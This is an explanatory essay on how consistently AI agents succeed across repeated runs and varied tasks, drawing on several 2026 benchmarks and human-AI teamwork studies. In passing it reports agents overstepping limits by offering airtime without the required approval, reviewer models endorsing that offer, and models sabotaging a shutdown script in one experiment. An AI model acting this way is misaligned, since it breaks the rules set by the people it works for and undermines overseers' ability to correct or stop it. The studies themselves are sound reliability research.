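An agent that has handled one refund correctly might fail if it had to handle the same refund again, or it might fail on the next customer's refund. Repeating a task from the same starting point tests for the first kind of failure, and changing the names, records and figures but not the kind of work tests for the second. Users tend not to separate the two. The worked example didn't separate them either, since it used the same p for each monthly task every month, even though a real office would have new refunds to handle each month.

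### Three runs of the same workday

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a job in a simulated company for one working day. The benchmark has 100 such days, in 60 occupations from customer service to auditing. The agent starts with a name, a position and a folder of background documents, and its work arrives by email, chat and calendar. Language models play its colleagues, who have their own roles and goals. The work is simple, such as updating a schedule or sending an email. The hard part is knowing who has to approve a decision, what the agent may tell a customer and when to wait for someone else. Each day has five or six checks on average, which are things the agent must or must not do, and another language model grades them. A run succeeds only if the agent passes every check.

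GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting for reasoning effort, was the best of the 20 combinations of model and setting. It solved 68.2 percent of the tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks where all three runs received a grade, its results were as follows, next to those of an imaginary agent with p = 0.68 on every task:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | p = 0.68 on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in three runs | 84.0% | 97% |
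| Solved every time | 50.0% | 32% |
| Solved on some runs but not all | 34.0% | 65% |
| Never solved | 16.0% | 3% |

Compared with the imaginary agent, the real one has more tasks that it solves in every run and more that it fails in every run, so its chance of success must differ between tasks. But it solved a third of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others, and chance plays a larger part here than it did for GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks. Barres and colleagues calculate an agreement of 0.47 between runs (95 percent interval 0.32 to 0.61), compared with roughly 0.67 for GPT-5.

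Their figures imply that the agent solved 47 tasks in all three runs, 21 in two, 11 in one and 15 in none. The chance that a run succeeds is 69 percent overall, 84 percent if another run of the same task succeeded and 36 percent if another run failed. About half of the failed runs were on tasks that the agent never solved.

Inconsistent grading contributed little to the mixed results. The grader assessed 1,057 of the runs three times each and gave the same verdict all three times on 98.1 percent of them. It may be too lenient, though. Human reviewers checked 73 earlier runs that it had passed and agreed that 8 should have failed, so the true share of tasks solved every time may be below 50 percent.

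### Two real agents near 50 percent

Two other models in the benchmark come close to the imaginary agents with which this comparison began. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both at their highest effort, have almost the same average but very different records:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a single run | 50% | 47% |
| Solved in all three runs | 40% | 24% |
| Solved in some runs | 21% | 47% |
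| Solved in no run | 39% | 29% |
| Agreement between runs | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Chance of success after one success | 86% | 67% |

GPT-6 Astra resembles the fixed-half agent, while Opus 5.5 falls between the mixed agent and the coin-flip agent. With the payoffs in the worked example, a user who kept delegating a task after one success would earn 0.58 per further run with GPT-6 Astra but only break even with Opus 5.5. A user who could check every result and retry safely would prefer Opus 5.5, which solved 71 percent of the tasks at least once, compared with 61 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

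These splits depend partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that at least one of four models, including these two, had failed at least once. A user's ordinary work would probably include more tasks that both agents always solve.

What a user learns about one agent is also only a rough guide to another. Barres and colleagues divided the variation in success rates into its sources, using the highest-effort runs of all eleven models. The general difficulty of a task explains 24 percent, the general strength of a model 18 percent and chance differences between runs 21 percent. The largest share, 37 percent, comes from particular models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks. After correction for chance, the success rates of two models across the tasks correlate at only 0.37 on average. A user who switches agents therefore has to learn again which tasks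 to delegate.

### When a retry comes too late

In one task, the agent acts as the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show, and the agent has to rebuild the schedule and inform everyone affected. A contract in its files requires the sales manager's written approval before anyone offers the advertiser a replacement slot. GPT-6.2 Astra passed all the checks in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered airtime without that approval, and in one of these it tried to withdraw the offer later that day.

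Pass@3 counts this task as solved. But the runs are independent only because the researchers can reset the simulated company to the same morning. In a real company, the advertiser would already expect the slot when the second attempt began. In 16 of the 32 tasks with mixed results, at least one failed run included an action the agent was required not to take. A new run does not undo any of these actions, though some may be easier to repair than others. For this kind of work, the 84 percent therefore overstates how often a user could succeed by retrying.

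The user might not notice such a failure. Barres and colleagues asked five language models to read the records of 446 runs, without the list of checks, and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the failed runs. The models read the two runs with the unapproved offer 30 times and approved every time. In 19 of those readings, their reasons described the offer and endorsed it. A real sales manager, unlike these models, would probably notice that someone had given away airtime, but the person who delegated the work might not.

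A user could partly foresee where these failures occur. On average, the eleven models passed 93 percent of the checks that an agent can meet alone with what it has, such as getting figures right. They passed 70 percent of the checks that depend on the agent's relationship to other people, and 61 percent of the subset that concern confidences and fair treatment. When the three strongest combinations failed a task with both kinds of check, they still passed every check of the first kind in 79 percent of those runs. A user might therefore let an agent draft an email to a customer but decide personally whether to send it. Knowing this doesn't help predict individual runs, since the agent in the television task had the same contract in its files all three times.

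An agent's success rate on a task can depend on which colleagues it works with. In a separate test on 30 tasks, the researchers changed which language model played the colleagues and found no significant change in any agent's average success rate. For GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort, the success rates on individual tasks hardly changed either, with correlations of about 0.9. But for DeepSeek 4.1, a weaker model, the correlation was 0.47 with one new set of colleagues, compared with 0.84 between two sets of runs with the original ones. Some failures that look fixed to a DeepSeek 4.1 user in one office would therefore not occur in another.

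### Ten versions of each type of task

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead of repeating it. They work at ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage IT requests, equipment orders and similar work. Their ServiceNow test has 33 types of task, such as ordering an item from a catalogue, creating a record or sorting a list. Each type has ten versions with different records and values, and the agent attempts each version once.

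One of their agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and sent commands to the platform from a terminal instead of clicking through web pages. It had no access to the platform's documentation and kept no notes from earlier tasks. It succeeded on 78.7 percent of the versions but handled all ten versions of only 40.6 percent of the types (13 of 32, so one type seems to be missing from the calculation). If every version had the same, independent chance of failure, it would have handled all ten versions of only about 9 percent of the types (0.787¹⁰), so its failures cluster in certain types of task.

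How much does one trial teach a user about the other nine versions? This depends on pass^2, where k now counts different versions instead of repeated runs. Bechard and colleagues don't report pass^2, but it follows from figures that they do report:

$$\text{pass\^{}}2 = \text{pass\^{}}1 + \frac{\text{pass\^{}}3 - \text{pass@}3}{3}.$$

For Opus 4.6 this gives 78.7 + (59.6 − 94.1)/3 = 67.2 percent. Dividing by 78.7 percent gives an 85 percent chance that a second version succeeds after a first one has. The same calculation for all four models, each working through a terminal, gives:

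| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.0% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| Types with all ten versions solved | 45.5% | 40.6% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| The same, if failures were independent | 7% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Another version succeeds after one success | 92% | 85% | 85% | 77% |
| Another version succeeds after one failure | 28% | 54% | 56% | 64% |
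| All nine others succeed after one success | 59% | 52% | 42% | 12% |

If a user sees Opus 4.6 succeed on one version of a task and then delegates the other nine, there is about an even chance that all nine will succeed, with 1.3 failures expected on average. After five successes on different versions, the chance that the remaining five all succeed is 81 percent with Opus 4.6 but only 33 percent with Sonnet 4.6.

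A first failure helps a user decide what to delegate to GPT-5.4 but not to Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.4 fails on one version of a task, it will probably fail on the next one too, so the user should drop that type of task. After a failure, Sonnet 4.6 still has a 64 percent chance of succeeding on the next version, so a user who drops the type gives up work that the agent can usually do.

This can change which model a user should prefer. With the payoffs of the worked example, a user who delegates all ten versions of every type gains an average of 3.6 per type with Opus 4.6, 3.1 with GPT-5.4 and 2.0 with Sonnet 4.6. If the user instead drops a type whenever its first version fails, the average gain rises to 4.3 with Opus 4.6, 5.5 with GPT-5.4 and 2.2 with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 overtakes Opus 4.6 under this rule because its failures are easier to avoid, although its success rate is slightly lower.

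### What repetition and variation each leave out

Bechard and colleagues point out that their test measures how well an agent copes with different versions, and not whether it would get the same result twice. Since the agent attempts each version only once, a failure on one version of a type may be random, or the agent may fail on that version every time. If each version has its own p, and $\bar p$ is the average for its type, the total variance has three parts:

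$$\mu(1-\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar p) + E[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid \text{type})] + E[p(1-p)].$$

These parts are the differences between types, between versions of one type, and, by chance, between runs of one version. Running every version more than once would isolate the chance differences. Trying each version once isolates the differences between types, which make up about 64 percent of the total for GPT-5.4, 31 percent for Opus 4.6 and 13 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Only the differences between types help a user who tries one version and delegates the rest, unless the user can also tell which versions are harder.

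An agent that always failed on the same two of ten versions would get an agreement of 1 in a repeated test, but this user would learn very little about the other versions from one successful trial.

Some evidence suggests that failures on particular versions recur. The researchers ran the whole ServiceNow test three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the terminal agent and two other kinds of agent. The standard deviation of the average score was between 0.5 and 1.4 points. If the terminal agent had the same chance of success on every version, its standard deviation would be about 2.3 points. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that chance explains well under half of the variation in outcomes. Differences between task types account for only about 28 percent with this model, so some versions are probably harder than others of the same type.

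Across the four models, terminal agents handled all ten versions of 69 percent of catalogue-order task types and 55 percent of record-creation task types, but they never handled all ten when the task required reading or calculating a value shown on screen. To read a figure from a chart, for example, a terminal agent has to recalculate it from the underlying data, and its result can differ from the chart's because of rounding or formatting. Rounding can vary between charts, so an agent that gets one figure right may get the next one wrong.

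The clearest fixed failure involves a feature that lets an administrator act as another user. All four models failed on all ten versions of the task. The platform accepted their requests without an error, but the requests had no effect because the feature depends on browser cookies. Agents that worked through a browser succeeded on 95 percent of the same tasks. A single trial would expose this failure if the user checked the result and not just the platform's reply.

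### Scientific code and vague instructions

How often repeated runs have different outcomes also depends on the kind of work. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour for each of 85 hard tasks, which involved repairing or rebuilding parts of programs that simulate oceans, plasmas and stars. Among the 14 models that made at least three valid attempts at every task, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure in 28 percent of model-task pairs.

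Gemini had mixed results on 33 of the 85 tasks, Kimi on 29 and Astra on only 8. Astra's average success rate was 63 percent. If it had had that chance of success on every task, it would have had mixed results on about 59 of them. Its agreement between runs was therefore about 0.87, so nearly all of its failures were on tasks that it failed repeatedly. Failed attempts can also repeat the same mistake. Geng and colleagues found nine failed attempts, across three tasks, that all made the same wrong edit.

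Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions for 48 tasks in *AM-BENCH*. They wrote seven versions of each task, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version.

With incomplete instructions, agents in the Codex harness (OpenAI's coding tool) succeeded in at least one of three runs in 36.1 percent of cases, compared with 28.1 percent for agents in the NullClaw harness. But NullClaw's agents succeeded in all three runs in 12.1 percent of cases, compared with 9.7 percent for Codex's. Codex is therefore the better choice for a user who can check and retry, and NullClaw for one who needs every run to succeed.

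Vague instructions also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, and the lowest when they were vague. A user who writes hurried requests may therefore choose the wrong agent by relying on scores from carefully written test tasks.

Incomplete instructions can also create fixed failures. When Huang and colleagues left out the rules about what the agent was allowed to do but still graded on them, agents finished the work in 77.5 percent of runs and succeeded in none, because every finished run broke one of the missing rules. With complete instructions, the average success rate was 76.5 percent. An employer who forgot to mention a rule might judge the work the same way. A user who repeated the incomplete request would see the agent fail every time and might conclude that it couldn't do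 the task, when it only needed to be told the rule.

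## Do more capable models fail more at random?

Each new generation of models fails less often than the last, but its remaining failures could be mostly fixed or mostly random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) split language models' errors into a systematic part and a varying part. It found that the varying part is a larger share of the errors when models reason for longer and, in some tests, when models are larger. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) reanalysed some of the same data and found that larger models vary less on four other measures.

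The first group was interested in AI safety. A powerful AI that fails systematically might consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, while failures that vary from run to run would look more like industrial accidents. A user deciding what to delegate is concerned more narrowly with whether a failure will happen again.

### Bias and variance on one question

Statisticians split error into bias, which is how far a model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error and call the result "error incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

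For multiple-choice questions, they calculate both parts from the logarithms of probabilities. Graham and colleagues show that, when the model answers with a single letter, the result is very close to a simple count:

$$\text{variance share} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g},$$

where $p_m$ is the share of answers that match the model's most common answer and $p_g$ is the share that are correct.

Suppose the correct answer is A, and in ten attempts the model answers B seven times, A twice and C once. Eight of the ten answers are wrong, and three of the ten differ from the most common answer, B. The variance share is therefore 3/8, or 38 percent, and the rest of the error is bias. If the model answered B all ten times, the variance share would be zero.

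A high variance share doesn't always mean that a retry might work. If the model answers B six times, C three times and D once, and all three answers are wrong, this is a fixed failure. The variance share is still 40 percent, because the wrong answers differ from one another.

The same can happen with code, where Hägele and colleagues score each automated test separately and use squared errors. For example, a bug fix might have to pass two tests. If half of an agent's attempts pass only the first test and the other half pass only the second, the agent never completes the task, but half of its error counts as variance.

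### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. Their tests included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) and SWE-bench Verified. They collected at least 30 answers to each question or runs of each task. For GPQA and MMLU, they usually put one of ten sets of worked examples before the question and collected three answers with each set. Some of the variance in those answers comes from changing the examples and would not appear if a user repeated the same request.

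Their most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer and on coding tasks where agents took more actions. Longer reasoning is partly a sign of difficulty, since accuracy was lower on those questions. To separate the two, the researchers also split each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

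*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the correlation but argues that it may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. The correlation is useful to users whichever explanation is right. If an agent takes unusually long over a familiar task, another run may well end differently.

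Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for questions with a fixed list of answers, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

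The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on the easier groups but a higher one on the hardest group. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 also had a higher share on the hardest group at its largest size, but Meta's Llama 3 did not.

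Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The experiment is clean, but such models are very far from an agent that handles refunds.

The revised summary of Anthropic's hot mess paper describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent", and concludes only that larger models won't reliably have more systematic errors. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, complained that the paper's abstract had emphasised the exceptions. For Gemma 3, the share of error due to variance fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the fifth.

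### Why the share rises with accuracy

Graham and colleagues argue that the measure itself can produce this rise. They invented sets of nine answers to one question and scored them with the original code. The last column below shows the variance share calculated with squared errors instead of logarithms.

| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Variance share | With squared errors |
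|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

If the most common answer is correct, $p_m$ and $p_g$ are equal and the variance share is 1, however rarely the model gets the question wrong. A model that is right eight times in nine on every question therefore gets the highest possible incoherence score, while one that makes the same mistake eight times in nine gets 0.125.

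These two scores describe the errors reasonably well. A model that is right eight times in nine on every question has only random failures, and one that is wrong in the same way eight times in nine comes close to a fixed failure. But the scores are misleading as a measure of how erratic a model is. The model in the first row almost always gives the same answer, yet it scores higher than the model in the last row, whose answers look like guesses.

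Over a set of questions, the variance share is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. If a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, that question adds only to the number of wrong answers. If a stronger model always gets the question right, it adds to neither number, so the share rises even though the stronger model's answers are no less stable.

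This isn't only a quirk of the logarithms. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, squared errors give

$$\text{variance share} = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{1-\mu} = \mu(1-\rho),$$

where μ is the average success rate and ρ is the agreement between runs. This is also the chance that a second run succeeds after a first one has failed, so it is a useful number for someone deciding whether to retry. But it rises with accuracy even if agreement doesn't change. With an agreement of 0.6, it is 12 percent for an agent that succeeds on 30 percent of its runs and 36 percent for one that succeeds on 90 percent.

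Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data for the three open-weight families. Entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread. Self-disagreement is how often two answers to the same question differ, and the flip rate is how often an answer differs from the model's most common one. The lapse rate is how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, and the same was true on GPQA.

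These measures have the opposite weakness, because they tend to fall as accuracy approaches 100 percent, even if every failure is still random. For example, if an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 60 to 90 percent, the lapse rate falls from 40 to 10 percent. The Princeton consistency score, on which smaller models often did at least as well as larger ones, has a similar weakness. When the four measures fall, answers vary less overall, but the remaining failures may be no more likely to repeat.

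An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Two models attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Never solved | Even chance | Always solved | Failures per 100 runs | Random failures | Random share of failures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75 | 15 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Larger model | 20 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 0.76 |

The larger model has fewer random failures, but they make up a larger share of its failures. Its runs also agree more often, so a user learns more from one success. A task that worked once has a 93 percent chance of working again, compared with 70 percent for the smaller model. After a failure, a retry has a 17 percent chance of working with the larger model and a 10 percent chance with the smaller one.

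Differences in accuracy less easily explain the finding about longer reasoning. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, which by itself would tend to reduce the variance share. Longer and shorter answers to the same question were also almost equally accurate.

### The authors' defence and other evidence

Hägele and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the re-analysis, but Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, had answered a similar objection from RobertM in February. RobertM pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score close to 1 for incoherence despite making hardly any errors, and did not find that reassuring about the goals the model might pursue. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure describes what errors look like when they occur, regardless of how common they are. He added that the effect of model size is complex and the effect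 of task length is "extremely robust".

The authors intended the formula to ignore the number of errors, so this defence answers the objection that an accurate model can get a high score, but not the point that the share can rise simply because a model has stopped making its systematic errors. In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

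Other studies also find that larger or stronger models vary less overall. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded versions of questions from four datasets. Larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often when questions were reworded. Letting the models reason at length improved both accuracy and consistency, although many answers still changed.

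*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its data-processing agent succeeded in all three runs on 65 tasks, failed in all three on 28 and had mixed results on 7. With GPT-4o, an older model, it failed every time on 41 tasks and had mixed results on 21 or 22. Tasks with mixed results therefore produced between 8 and 14 percent of the failed runs with Sonnet 4.5 and between 15 and 26 percent with GPT-4o. The stronger model had fewer random failures, and they made up a smaller share of its failures. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend, but they show that this share doesn't have to rise with capability.

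Hard tasks don't always produce random failures either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents built on four models repeatedly on 200 questions, 36 of which were hard for the models as a group. In 61 of the 144 pairings of a model with a hard question, the agent used at most two different sequences of actions across its runs. The grader marked the agent wrong in 52 of those 61. By the study's estimate, about 70 percent of the 52 were true cases of an agent committing to a wrong answer. A user who took steady behaviour as a sign of success would usually have been mistaken on these questions.

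### Ambiguous requests and indifferent models

Graham and colleagues also object that a model can give different answers to the same question without reasoning badly. The question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the options. This objection applies to every measure of variation.

They illustrate ambiguity with an experiment in which models had to solve problems and also allow someone to shut them down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers clearly instructed the models that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared. Their example of indifference comes from tests that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

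To reduce both effects, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic each took the same position all 20 times on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. Models that the researchers had retrained on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves much more. The commercial models' results suggest that ambiguity or indifference may cause some of the variation in other tests, though companies also train their models to answer this kind of question consistently. Agent tasks are also much longer than these questions, which leaves more room for chance.

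Requests to agents are often vaguer than these questions. Four of the 19 tasks in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) are deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". An agent could reasonably summarise the relevant emails on one run and draft an agenda on the next. If the user wanted an agenda and the agent chose each reading half the time, p would be 0.5 and the agent would look like the coin-flip agent, even if it did both jobs perfectly. If it always chose the emails, the failure would look fixed, as when the AM-BENCH researchers graded agents on rules they had left out.

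An agent can also fail at random because it has no reason to prefer one option to another. If two meeting slots are free, for example, its choice may vary from run to run. If the user needed the morning slot but didn't say so, some runs will fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested whether clearer instructions help agents that operate a computer. When the tasks were rewritten to state what the grader would check, without adding details that would make the work trivial, agents succeeded more often across repeated runs. The rewriting drew on the grading program, which most users don't have. But a user usually knows what result they want and can put it in the request before running the agent again. If the results stop varying, ambiguity was probably the cause, and the user can delegate the task with the clearer request. If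 they still vary, the cause is more likely ordinary random failure.

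## How people learn where an AI fails

The user in the worked example kept a separate record for each of 100 recurring tasks. Real work is rarely that uniform, so users look for a rule, for example that the agent handles refunds well but gets exchanges wrong. Such a rule is a guess at what researchers call the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Some error boundaries are much easier to find than others, and users benefit from a failure being fixed only if they can find its boundary.

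### A game with an AI called Marvin

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass by, and the player labels each one as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting good advice earns 4 cents and accepting bad advice costs 16. The player gets feedback after every object.

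Players can't learn to recognise defects themselves, because the software makes up the rule for defects at random. They can earn money only by learning when Marvin is wrong. Accepting one wrong answer from Marvin loses as much as accepting four right answers earns, so accepting makes money only when Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time.

The researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, for each version of the game. To exclude people who weren't really trying, they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of results. This probably also removed some people who tried and failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it was, especially in the hardest versions.

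In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and soon stopped trusting Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice about small blue circles. After several more losses, the worker began overriding Marvin on small blue circles too, and then made a mistake on a small red one. The worker started treating all small circles the same way only after that. Most of this worker's wrong choices came before round 45.

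This worker's early rule was too narrow. A rule can also be too broad, as when a player distrusts Marvin on everything small. A narrow rule is the more expensive mistake in this game. It costs the player 16 cents for each failure it misses, while a player with a broad rule forgoes only 4 cents for each good recommendation refused.

### Simple and complicated boundaries

Workers earned more when the boundary was simple, with Marvin failing on one combination of two features, such as red squares, rather than on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. The features used in each kind of rule varied between workers, in case some features were easier to notice.

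Earnings also generally fell as the objects had more visible features. With three features that each have two values, there are 12 possible rules that combine two features, such as "red squares" or "small circles". With five features there are 40, and with ten there are 180. When an agent gets an invoice wrong, the user has many more than ten features to consider, including the supplier, the currency, the length of the file and the wording of the request.

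For a given number of visible features, people earned more when the rule for Marvin's failures used more of those features, such as small red squares instead of all squares. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. But if all kinds of object were equally common, the longer rule would also have covered fewer objects and left more good advice to accept, so earnings may have risen partly because Marvin was more accurate.

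### Errors on both sides of the boundary

In those versions Marvin always failed inside the failing region and never outside it. Three other versions added randomness. The first column of this table gives the chances of error, which nobody told the workers. The next three columns are calculated for a failing region that contains a quarter of the objects, as "small circles" would if all kinds were equally common.

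| Chance of error outside / inside the failing region | Marvin's accuracy | Share of errors outside the region | Earnings per 100 objects for a player who knows the rule | Workers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100% | 75.0% | 0% | $3.00 | Improved with practice |
| 0 / 85% | 78.8% | 0% | $3.00 | Improved with practice |
| 0 / 70% | 82.5% | 0% | $3.00 | Improved with practice |
| 15% / 85% | 67.5% | 35% | $0.75 | Stayed near 50% correct |

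Randomness inside the failing region slowed workers' learning but didn't prevent it. In the first three versions, the share of workers making the best choice rose over the rounds and reached 100 percent by the end. When Marvin also made occasional errors outside the region, the share hardly moved from 50 percent. Chance alone can't explain such a low share, because a player who knew the rule would have correctly predicted whether Marvin was right in 85 percent of rounds.

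The gap in error rates between the two regions doesn't explain the difference either. Marvin's error rate was 70 percentage points higher inside the region than outside it in both the third and fourth versions, but workers learned where it failed only in the third.

One reason is that a single error is much weaker evidence when errors can happen anywhere. Suppose a player knows that the rule combines two of three features. If Marvin never fails outside the region, one error on a small red circle cuts the 12 possible rules to three: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. Another error on a small blue circle leaves only small and circular. In the fourth version, where Marvin can also fail outside the region, the same two errors don't rule out any of the 12 rules. After seeing them, even a perfect reasoner who began with all 12 rules equally likely would give the right rule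 only a 52 percent chance. Real players also have to remember what they saw, and they don't know what form the rule takes.

Another reason is that the fourth version offers very little reward for learning. Outside the failing region, accepting Marvin's advice is worth 4 cents in the first three versions but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent in the fourth, so a worker who gives up and always presses "compute" loses little. The experiment can't separate the effect of this small reward from the difficulty of learning, and it includes only one version with errors both inside and outside the region. A 5 percent error rate outside the region would have left 3 cents per acceptance, and workers might have coped with it.

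Bansal and colleagues conclude that AIs with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance, depending partly on how random their errors are. But the four versions could have had the same accuracy only if the failing region changed size. For all four to be 80 percent accurate, the region would have to contain 20, 24 and 29 percent of the objects in the first three versions and 7 percent in the fourth. In the fourth, 70 percent of the errors would then fall outside the region. So the fourth version differed from the others either in accuracy or in having a smaller share of its errors covered by the rule. Either difference would make the game harder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

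The general point still holds despite this problem, because it also follows from the payoffs. A player who accepts every answer from an AI that is 85 percent accurate, with errors scattered evenly, would earn $1.00 per 100 objects. With an AI that is 80 percent accurate but makes all its errors on small circles, a player who has learned that rule would earn $3.20. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can learn.

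### Failures that repeat but look random

An error that looks random to a player in this game may not vary from run to run. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a boundary can look blurred to a user. The AI may follow a simple rule that gets a few borderline cases wrong, the outcome may be partly unpredictable, or the AI and the user may have access to different features. The third can happen in this game because Marvin can use features of an object that the player never sees.

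The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose it fails on every spreadsheet with hidden columns, and its user doesn't know which spreadsheets have them. These are fixed failures, but the user sees an agent that usually works and sometimes doesn't, as in Marvin's fourth version.

Workers learned to handle Marvin's third version even though its results in the failing region were quite random, as it often got objects there right. They needed a recognisable group of objects on which Marvin never failed. The agents that METR and others have tested solve some tasks on every run, but this helps users only if those tasks have something visible in common.

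### When an update moves the failures

People need many rounds to learn where an AI fails, and an update can undo that learning. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in their companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, that updating to a more accurate AI can make the human-AI team perform worse. This can happen when the new version fails on cases where the user has learned to trust the old one. They call an update compatible to the extent that it still gets right what the old version got right.

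The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 small circles in every 100 objects. A player who knows this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. An update then corrects all 20 errors but adds 10 new ones on large squares, raising Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. A player who still rejects only the small circles now accepts 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and earns only $1.20. If the update had instead corrected 10 of the errors on small circles and added no new ones, accuracy would also have been 90 percent, but the same player would still have earned $3.20.

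To recover, the player in the first case has to learn two things. Avoiding large squares brings earnings back up to $2.80, still less than before the update. Earnings pass the old level, at $3.60, only when the player also starts to trust Marvin on small circles. New failures are easy to discover because they cost money, but improvements are harder to discover with an agent, because a user who has stopped delegating a kind of task doesn't see that the new version can do it.

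Bansal and colleagues also trained AIs for three high-stakes classification tasks and found that ordinary training methods don't produce compatible updates. They propose adding a training penalty for new errors on cases the old version got right. Developers can then choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. The penalty is easy to define for classification because every case has one right answer. The developer of a general-purpose agent would first have to decide which of its users' many tasks to protect from new errors.

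### What people infer about tasks they have not tried

Marvin's players saw the same few kinds of object again and again, but users of a general-purpose AI also have to guess how it will do on work they have never given it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change the estimate. The questions came from 79 test categories in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

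For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what someone expects of it in arithmetic. To find pairs that would change people's estimates, the researchers trained a small language model to predict them. Its predictions were fairly accurate (0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which means that people generalize in similar ways.

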